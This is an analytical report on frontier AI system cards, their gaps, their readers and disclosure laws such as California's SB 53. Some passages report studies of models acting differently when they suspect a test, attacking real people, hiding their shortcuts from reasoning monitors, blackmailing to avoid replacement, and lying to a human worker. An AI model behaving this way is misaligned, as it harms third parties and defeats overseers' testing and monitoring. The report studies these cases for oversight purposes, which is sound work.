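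SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is more informative. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It examined several configurations, including one without any biological safeguards. With the separate safety filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests to evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. With the full safeguards on, the model had refused throughout. Readers would not have learned from the final figures alone that an earlier version had this weakness or that an outside tester had found it.

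### What companies promise to report

Companies' safety frameworks vary widely in how far they commit to sharing evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores for commitments to share evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%.

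The researchers work at SaferAI, which signed the open letter asking for stronger publication rules in the EU Code. Their standard is demanding, and AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop their practices. But the researchers also used a more modest benchmark, a company that adopted the best commitment already made by any of the 12 on each criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median.

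The scores measure written promises, not conduct, so a company with a weak framework may still publish a detailed card. But if it has made no firm promise, it is free to publish less next time. Many frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and some had become weaker without a clear explanation. California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but vague promises remain hard to enforce.

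### One test in one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic used the VCT to judge whether the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The model scored 0.58 out of 1. The table shows how much the card's section on biological tests discloses about that result.

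| | What Anthropic reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Multiple-choice virology questions with images | The number of questions and a sample |
| Attempts | The score is an average over all trials | The number of trials |
| Elicitation | An updated version of the test allows for newer models' reasoning and effort settings | The settings, prompts and tools used for this score |
| Human baseline | Experts averaged 0.221 | Who the experts were, how many took part and under what conditions |
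| Uncertainty | A chart with 95% confidence intervals | The intervals as numbers in the text |
| Outside testers | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety supplied the test | Whether anyone outside Anthropic ran it on this model |

Anthropic writes that its earlier cards describe the test in detail, so some of the missing facts may be public. Readers have to find the right card and work out whether anything has changed since.

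Anthropic also leaves unclear which version of the model produced the score. It writes that it ran all the evaluations in this part of the card on the final version. Two pages later, it explains that refusals lowered some scores, so several results in this group of tests come from an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Using that version is a sensible way to measure ability, but Anthropic doesn't specify which results came from it.

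Anthropic published the scores of two older models on both the old and the updated versions of the test, which is especially useful for interpreting small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their ranking. Mythos 5.1 trails Mythos 5 by 0.01 on the updated version, and readers can see that this gap means very little because changing how Anthropic ran the test moved scores by 0.03 or 0.04.

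The score is well above the expert average, which Anthropic uses as its threshold for a notable result, but both older models had also passed it. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the new model is more dangerous. Anthropic already applies the safeguards meant for models that can help make known weapons. It is harder to judge whether the model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could not, citing poor strategic judgement, a lack of original ideas and mistakes that only experts would catch.

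Readers can examine some of the evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic published the scale on which experts rated the model's help, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insights of a world-leading specialist). Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third expert gave it 0, and Anthropic reported the disagreement. Anthropic also said it had little confidence in another test, on evading DNA screening, and planned to drop it.

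Readers cannot tell from the card what result would have changed the conclusion about new weapons. The problem persisted in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model stayed below the threshold, but asked what figure would have put it above. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers cannot tell how many days would have put the model above the threshold.

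This is one test in a card from one of the more open companies, so it can't represent the industry. Even in this fairly favourable case, an outside expert could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but could not repeat the test from the card's description.

### When a model suspects a test

Even if a company filled every gap in that table, the results might still mislead, because some models can tell that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

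To see why this matters, suppose that a fictional model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes a situation to be real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will observe misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

of them. The developer could publish that figure with complete honesty and a full account of its method. In ordinary use, if the model seldom suspected a test, the rate would be close to 10%.

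The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to the real concern by using tools that read a model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. Readers need that information to know how far to adjust the published results.

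A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, because it believes nothing is at stake. During a cyber evaluation at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, the older Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The investigators therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

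When a model suspects it is being tested, good behavior is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. A developer still should not dismiss bad behavior on the ground that the model thought the situation was fake.

### A training error that Google disclosed

Testers often learn what a model suspects by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only if the model writes down the considerations that guide it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

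A developer can cause this damage by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success on its own. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model, at least in part, to stop writing about its shortcuts.

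Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers can use the account to check their own training for the same mistake, and it is also useful to anyone reading a card in which a model appears to have stopped discussing bad behaviour. The new laws do not clearly require such an account, since California's list of what a release report must contain does not mention errors in training.

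## Who has used model and system cards, and for what?

Researchers and journalists have read the system cards of frontier models, and in several cases this led to new tests or political action. There is much less evidence about whether the companies and agencies that buy AI use the cards, and none of the main studies of AI documentation measures its use by courts, investors or insurers.

People can also use a card without leaving any public trace. A bank might reject a model because of a figure in its card and never tell anyone.

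### Do better cards bring more users?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, counted 74,970 downloadable models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 32,000, or 43%, had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because developers who expect a large audience have more reason to write a card, and famous models attract downloads anyway. Only 15.4% of the cards had a section on evaluation, so most readers would have found little about testing in them.

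The researchers also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a new card of about 600 words for each model. They posted the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card.

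| | Models given a card | Their change in downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change for comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The estimated effect of the cards is the change in the models that got one minus the change in the comparison models. The effect is 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 percentage points for the first batch, which is practically zero, but it is large for the second batch.

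Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after each batch, and the comparison models would have lost the same holiday traffic. Chance is at least as plausible, because with only 16 models in the second batch, one or two sudden successes could have raised the average considerably.

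The comparison group makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the 90.5% figure. It still shows only that a new card may increase downloads for some models, and the researchers call for larger randomised studies.

The result is hard to apply to frontier models. On Hugging Face, the card appears on the model's download page, and the experiment added a page or two where there had been almost no information. A company that wants a frontier model has probably heard of it already and usually pays for access through an API, and the model's card may run to 200 pages.

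Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card informs people about risk. An effective warning should deter some people the model doesn't suit. A card that increases downloads may be helping users, but it may also be advertising the model.

### What practitioners say

Interviews in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), a study of a more interactive design, suggest why people might not read a card. One participant said that some people read all the documentation first while others turn to it only when they have a problem, and wondered how many would read a whole card in advance "when they're actually on the job". Another thought the standard card was fantastic for an engineer but wasn't sure it gave the engineer's client what they needed.

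Other readers want more detail. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short document about the risks and benefits of particular uses of AI, such as biometric checkouts. One compliance expert found the card helpful overall but wanted more guidance on complex aspects of the system, and another complained that it did not fully explain some of its material. A card short enough for a busy engineer may therefore leave out detail that a compliance officer needs.

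*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that companies can't easily feed most system cards into the software they use for audits and internal rules, because the cards are PDFs or web pages. The paper argues for what adopters need but doesn't measure what they do. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) reports interviews with developers about how they write documentation, so it says little about how others read it.

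The most recent interviews, reported in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), included people who use test results to inform policy. The paper lists 12 interviewees, although elsewhere it gives the number as ten. The interviewees included company testers, staff who run evaluations at government agencies, and a policy assistant in Europe. All the policy interviewees said that policymakers have little time and need clear takeaways. They also wanted to know whether a result came from the developer or from someone independent. Technical interviewees cared more about whether they could repeat the test.

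The researchers found their interviewees through their own networks and showed them a tool the team had built, so the generally positive comments about the tool are weak evidence. The interviews are better evidence of what readers want from test results, but they don't show how often anyone consults a system card.

Someone comparing models may not need the card. Reuel and colleagues collected 213 public test results for GPT-5, of which only 27 came from OpenAI and the rest from other organisations. The results sometimes differed, with scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The collection relies partly on public leaderboards, so it may understate how much developers report, but it shows that buyers interested mainly in general ability have many other sources. They have fewer alternatives to a developer's own tests of dangerous abilities, though they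 may also be less interested in those.

None of these studies counted the readers of a frontier system card or tested what they understood.

### Government buyers now have to ask

The US government has made cards part of its purchasing rules. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave federal agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies for buying large language models. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must ask vendors for model, system or data cards that summarise the training process, the risks and safeguards, and the model's benchmark scores. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) put the memo into effect through a mandatory department-wide purchasing policy.

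These rules require agencies to request cards, but an official could file one without reading it. The memo also has the narrow purpose of enforcing the Trump administration's principles on political bias in AI. An official could follow it carefully by checking a card for political slant and still skip the pages on biological weapons.

In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in drafting the code, points out that companies buying a model need documentation to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties. But under the EU's rules, developers give these companies much of this information directly, so they may have less need for a public card.

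### A regulator that decided nobody was reading

US health regulators have repealed a documentation requirement partly because they saw no sign that anyone used the information. Since January 2025, the rule had required makers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as one that warns of sepsis. These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was intended for, its known limits and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes these disclosures as AI model cards.

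The health department proposed the repeal in the Federal Register (2025). It wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified" this information. It also knew of no published research showing that the duty had improved how hospitals chose AI tools. The department had previously estimated that better sepsis prediction could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable.

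That conclusion goes too far, because the department treated a lack of evidence that people used the information as evidence that nobody did. The duty was less than a year old. Records of who opened a page inside a hospital's software would normally stay with the hospital or the vendor, and the department did not mention trying to collect them. Its only direct evidence of non-use came from the software developers, who wanted the duty removed and said that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the information.

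They may well be right about a nurse on a busy ward, but the information is probably most useful to the person who decides whether the hospital should switch on a tool. That person may need to read it only once, and a thousand clinicians could benefit without reading it.

The department gave other reasons for the repeal: the burden on developers, a presidential order to remove barriers to AI, and the unfairness of regulating certified software while other companies sold similar tools without these duties. A regulator can also reasonably expect a costly rule to show some benefit in time. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule from the department's health technology office, takes effect 60 days after its publication in late October, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027.

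### Researchers and rival laboratories

Researchers are the easiest readers to trace, because they publish their work. They have scored system cards, checked them against reporting standards and written long reviews within days of a release.

One published result led outsiders to run a new test. After OpenAI reported equal virology scores for o3 and o1, SecureBio retested both models in a harder format and found a gap between their scores. OpenAI seems to have adopted that format later, but the public record doesn't show why. SecureBio has also tested models for OpenAI directly, so it could have recommended the change privately. But other readers could see the problem with the original test only because OpenAI had published both scores and named the format it used.

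Rival developers have an obvious interest in each other's cards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a map of who acts on test results, lists competitors' performance among the information that developers watch, and says they adjust their training in response to benchmark results. It does not measure how often this happens, or whether developers learn about competitors from cards or from leaderboards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported results on the virology test. They may have copied one another, or each may have heard about the test from its makers.

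A rival would also have little reason to say that it had learned something. Google's account of accidentally penalising what a model wrote in its reasoning could easily have led another company to check its own training. If it found the same mistake, the public might never hear about it.

### Journalists, and a card that many people misread

Journalists have turned individual findings from system cards into major news stories. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and in one version of the test it made this threat in 84% of attempts. The BBC and many other outlets reported the finding.

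A month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers, many of which also resorted to blackmail. It released the code so that others could repeat the tests. Wide public attention and this larger study both followed the card, but Anthropic might have done the study without the publicity.

An earlier card, which OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023, gave rise to a misleading story. It described a test by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Many people concluded that an AI had decided by itself to hire a human and then deceived them.

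In an essay that June, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compared the card with the testers' fuller account. She pointed out that a human had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The model did lie, but the card left out most of the help it had received. OpenAI did report that the model had been ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but this finding attracted much less attention than the anecdote. A few more sentences about method would have prevented much of the misunderstanding.

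Alarming anecdotes can also serve as marketing, because they make a model seem powerful. Thorough documentation can mislead by reassuring readers. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as proof of good testing, although a developer can complete the documentation without testing well.

Journalists have also reported on missing cards. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after TechCrunch asked why there was none, though it may have planned to do so anyway. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released the model. Google said it was keeping them. The parliamentarians could complain only because cards had become common enough for people to notice a missing one.

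### Governments, courts, investors and insurers

At least one government report has also cited findings from system cards. In their 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues used risk findings from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that the dangers had grown since the governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. They also noted gaps in public information about testing. California enacted SB 53 three months after the report, and the legislature included several of the report's principles in the law's findings.

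Both the information in the cards and the omissions from them thus helped make the case for compulsory disclosure. Nobody can say how much the cards affected the outcome, because lawmakers also heard from companies, campaigners and researchers.

Regulators such as the EU's AI Office may have less use for public cards because they can get fuller documents in confidence. The office could still compare the two and ask a developer why it had left something out of the public card, but confidentiality rules would make it hard for outsiders to learn that the office had asked.

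Researchers could fairly easily find out whether courts have used system cards by searching complaints and judgments for references to them, since many court documents are public. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the attorney general a reason to read cards closely. The ban has applied only since January 2026, so a lack of judgments under it would not yet mean much.

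*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* suggests that investment flows towards models with high scores. Investors can get those scores from a leaderboard, however, so this doesn't show that any of them read about the safety tests. Insurers could use a card to decide whether to cover a company that relies on a model, or how much to charge. They rarely publish how they set premiums, so the lack of public examples is very weak evidence that they ignore cards.

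### How to find out whether buyers use cards

A regulator could begin by counting. Suppose it recruits 300 companies that are choosing a frontier model and records whether anyone involved opens the system card before the decision. If 1% of such companies normally open the card, the probability that none of the 300 would do so is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A count of zero would therefore be good evidence that fewer than about 1% of similar buyers open the card. The US health department had no comparable sample. It found no readers in public sources, but that could have happened at almost any level of use.

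People may open a card without using it, so researchers would also need an experiment. They could ask purchasing teams to choose between two fictional models for a particular job. One would be cheaper, but a test result in its card would show that it was unsuitable. The researchers would randomly assign a third of the teams to receive the full cards, a third to receive a one-page summary that included the crucial result, and the rest to receive only prices and general benchmark scores.

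If the teams with full cards chose the unsuitable model as often as the teams with no card, the full cards would have made no difference. If the summary changed the teams' choices but the full card did not, buyers would have shown that they cared about the information, and the problem would be the card's length or layout. The department's evidence could not distinguish between these possibilities.

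The experiment would suit ordinary buyers better than researchers. A card can be worth publishing even if almost everyone ignores it, as long as one expert finds a serious mistake and tells the others. To measure that benefit, investigators could collect corrections to developers' test results and trace how each error was found.

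## Does making disclosure compulsory improve it?

Disclosure laws in other fields have generally led more organisations to report, though often late. The evidence that the reports were accurate is weaker, and researchers have had trouble telling whether the laws or other factors caused changes in behaviour. SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, too short for a firm judgement, but its early record shows some limits of a duty to publish.

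### Why companies may disclose too little by choice

A well-known economic argument suggests that no law should be necessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that the company with the best result has a strong incentive to publish it. Buyers then judge the remaining companies by their average result, so the best of these publishes too. This repeats until only the company with the worst result stays silent, and everyone can guess that its result is the worst.

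The argument works only if publishing is easy, readers can tell that a published result is true, and they know that companies that publish nothing have results. Readers of system cards often don't know which tests a developer ran, and they can't check most of the tests it reports. They may also be too trusting. In 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin described laboratory games in which players weren't suspicious enough when someone withheld a number, so those with bad numbers gained by withholding them.

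In a study published in 2000, Alan Mathios found a similar pattern in American supermarkets. While labelling was voluntary, all the low-fat salad dressings carried nutrition labels, but most of the fattier dressings, which shoppers most needed to know about, did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once every bottle had a label.

Publishing test results can also hurt a company more than staying silent. In 2025, Anthropic received most of the bad publicity for its blackmail test, although its later tests found the same behaviour in many rivals' models. A developer that never ran such a test had nothing embarrassing to report. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls that in 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted companies would drop their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors paying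 for huge training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. A duty that applies to every large developer weakens this pressure. Brookings, a US think tank, argues that SB 53 makes competition fairer because much of it makes binding what the major companies already claimed to do.

A law could also make reports comparable, which is hard when each company chooses its own format. But SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law doesn't state the prerequisites for comparable reports and outside audits.

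Finally, a duty to disclose can provide a remedy for misleading reports. Consumer law already lets officials sue companies for deceptive claims, but a company can reduce that risk by publishing less. SB 53 also makes it unlawful to fail to publish the required summary.

The penalties may still be too small to make developers comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that breaches of California's unfair competition law carry penalties of at most $2,500 each. A developer might rationally break a rule on disclosing training data to avoid giving evidence to someone suing over copyright or privacy. Developers could also withhold safety test results if a poor result might later support a claim for damages. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is much higher, but it is small next to the cost of a lawsuit over a serious accident.

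### Why a duty may make disclosure worse

Testing methods are immature, and a law could keep a bad one in use. Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that a benchmark loses its value as models learn to solve its questions. They cite SuperGLUE, a language test on which models outscored humans within 18 months. If a law had required developers to publish their SuperGLUE scores, those scores would soon have been useless.

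Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring developers to disclose facts about whichever test they chose, such as the model version and the number of attempts. These facts will matter however testing changes. Reports on different tests would still be hard to compare, so a regulator would probably have to update the list of required facts from time to time.

A second worry is that lawyers will replace candid statements with safer ones. If an engineer wants to write that a model did well on a dangerous task and that nobody fully understands why, a lawyer might prefer to say that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Developers may word their promises even more cautiously, because SB 53 makes each developer's framework binding and a vague framework is harder to break.

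California reduced the first part of this problem with its exemption for good-faith statements, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists among the late amendments. But the exemption gives developers no reason to make firm promises.

Publication can also help people who want to do harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, warns that model cards, which help honest users find models with good safeguards, also help offenders find models without them. The danger is greatest with models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix a copy that an offender already has. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, it is usually better to fix the weakness before publishing the result. Developers can redact details of any weaknesses that remain, though an offender might still learn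 something from an obvious gap.

Rivals and model trainers can exploit published test questions too. Esposito and Zhang model this by multiplying a question's power to distinguish between AI models by (1 − z), where z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become to models or their developers. Publishing every question pushes z towards 1, so the test loses nearly all of its power. But if a developer publishes one of 100 equally useful questions, the test loses at most about 1% of its power, as long as that question doesn't make the others more predictable.

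Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend publishing test procedures but keeping secret any test questions that are still in use. This is a good general rule, and it fits the STREAM standard's request for a single sample item. Elicitation is the difficult exception, because a published elicitation procedure can also serve as instructions for misuse.

A reporting duty would burden small developers more than large ones. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but 0.01% from one earning $20 billion. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by applying its risk-reporting duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. An earlier version set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The higher threshold protects more start-ups but leaves more of the industry uncovered.

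### Can the state make a company describe its risks?

Compulsory disclosure also faces a constitutional objection in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government may require a seller to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Many other forms of compelled speech face strict scrutiny, and the government usually loses those cases because it must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

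*X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court decided in September 2024, shows where a transparency law can fail. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to give figures on how they dealt with such posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued. A trial judge treated the reports as factual commercial disclosures and declined to block the law.

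The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they went beyond the terms of a transaction and required companies to express opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting provisions would probably fail. The judges suggested that a narrower law might survive, such as one requiring a company to disclose only whether it moderated a category of posts, not how it defined the category. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

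SB 53 is easier to defend in some respects. A statement that a model solved 48 of 100 hacking exercises within five attempts is factual and concerns a product the company sells, and few people would call it a political opinion. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the same court let a city require phone shops to inform customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure, so it doesn't reject every compulsory safety notice.

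But SB 53 also asks developers to assess catastrophic risk, which involves judgement. A month before the X decision, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, partly because it forced them to give opinions about harm. That law concerned children's exposure to lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a court could easily distinguish them.

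The factual layers of disclosure are therefore probably the safest to require. A rule requiring a company to disclose the score, the model version and the number of attempts would be easier to defend, and more useful to an outside expert, than one requiring it to explain how dangerous its product is. These court decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, where other appeals courts may reach different conclusions.

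### How three older laws were designed

Three older duties have lasted long enough, or produced enough data, for researchers to study their effects.

| | US clinical trial results | US Toxics Release Inventory | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Those responsible for most trials of regulated drugs and devices beyond the earliest stage | Industrial sites with at least ten full-time employees that handle enough of a listed chemical | Online platforms, with extra duties above 45 million EU users |
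| What they report | Summary results, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date | Yearly releases of each chemical | Individual moderation decisions, regular statistics and, for the largest, risk assessments |
| Format | Fixed fields in a public register | A standard form | Fixed fields in a public database, and later a standard template for statistics |
| Outside check | Quality review by the register's staff | Limited, and sites may estimate their releases | Yearly independent audit of the largest platforms |
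| Maximum penalty | More than $10,000 a day | Originally $25,000 a day | 6% of worldwide turnover |

All three specify what to report in much more detail than SB 53 does. Any success they had may therefore be partly due to a prescribed format, which California has not adopted.

### Clinical trials: more results, often late

Congress made it compulsory to report clinical trial results in 2007, after companies had left unfavourable results unpublished. Constance Zou and colleagues (2018) studied 142 trials behind 37 drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. The public register had results for only 10% of the trials from before the law, but for all of the trials from after it. Trials with positive results were about 1.5 times as likely to be published as other trials before the law, and this gap disappeared afterwards. The sample covers only drugs that won approval, and their makers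 had strong reasons to satisfy the regulator.

Compliance was much worse across all trials. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Only 13% reported results within a year, and 38% had reported by September 2013. A clearer rule took effect in 2017. When Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due under it, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The regulator had not fined anyone by early 2020.

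The two groups of trials differ, so the rise from 13% to 41% is only a rough measure of the new rule's effect. Still, the figures suggest that a duty to report can increase reporting even when enforcement is weak, and that many organisations will ignore a duty they don't expect to be enforced. Drug companies complied more often than universities, perhaps because they have specialist staff and deal with the regulator regularly.

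Accuracy is harder to judge. Daniel Hartung and colleagues (2014) compared register entries with journal articles for 110 trials and found that the value of the main result differed in 20% of them. They couldn't always tell which version was right, but nobody could have made the comparison before the register existed.

Trials themselves may have changed. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later. All the later trials had been publicly registered in advance, which makes it harder to change the main measure after seeing the data. Improvements in standard care could also explain part of the drop, because they may have made it harder for new treatments to do better. If registration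 caused the drop, the useful step was fixing the measure beforehand. AI developers could do the same by publishing, before a test, which score would change their conclusion.

### Toxic releases: a large fall, partly on paper

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It required industrial sites to report their toxic releases, starting with those from 1987. No comparable national record had existed, so the requirement clearly increased disclosure. But by an early estimate, about a third of the sites it covered failed to report in the first year. John Brehm and James Hamilton (1996) studied compliance in Minnesota and concluded that ignorance of the law explained more of the failures than evasion did.

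Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Hamilton (1995) estimated that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first data came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is some of the best evidence that compulsory disclosure can change behaviour, because it links the publicity to what particular companies did next.

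But the fall in releases was probably smaller than it looked. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that some large reported drops did not appear in the air readings. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unusual pattern of first digits, which can be a sign of careless or invented numbers. Bennear (2008) calculated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from sites falling below the threshold for reporting. A site that used slightly less of a chemical could drop out of the record while still releasing almost as much. Other environmental rules also became stricter in the 1990s, and the studies can't fully separate the effects of those rules from the effect of disclosure.

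The inventory had two advantages that AI test reports lack. It used a common unit, pounds of a named chemical, so a newspaper could rank the polluters in its town. Researchers could also check the reports against independent data from air monitors. A score on a developer's private hacking test can't be ranked or checked this way.

### Platforms: vast amounts of data, uncertain value

The Digital Services Act is the closest comparison, because it makes large technology companies report on how they manage risks from their products. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms sent to the EU's public database in its first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' separate transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Some of the problems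 arose because the database's fields did not always suit what platforms needed to report.

In 2025 Gautam Kishore Shahi and colleagues examined 1.58 billion moderation decisions from eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election. They found no significant change in how platforms moderated posts around the vote, and many of the earlier faults in the data remained. Either the platforms had not adapted or the database was too crude to show that they had. Nobody has equally detailed records from before the Act, so these studies can't show whether the duty itself changed moderation.

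EU officials have at least enforced the Act. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under it, charging X €120 million, partly because X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and the company had obstructed researchers' access to data. The case concerned missing and unusable information, which officials can prove more easily than a false risk assessment.

### SB 53: frameworks before and after January 2026

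The best before-and-after evidence on frontier developers concerns changes to their safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each important change, Zhu assessed whether a reader of the developer's own explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

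In the eight revisions that came with some explanation but no marked-up text showing every edit, 64% of the important changes were "silent" by a strict test. By a more lenient test, which accepted an explanation that mentioned the general kind of commitment affected, 30% were silent. Across all 12 revisions studied in detail, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one.

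SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes, so silence might have been expected to fall after it took effect. It rose slightly.

| | Revisions completed before January 2026 | Revisions completed later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of revisions with an explanation | 3 | 5 |
| Important changes in them | 153 | 239 |
| Silent, by the strict test | 60% | 67% |
| Weakened, among changes to existing commitments in all revisions studied | 78% | 72% |

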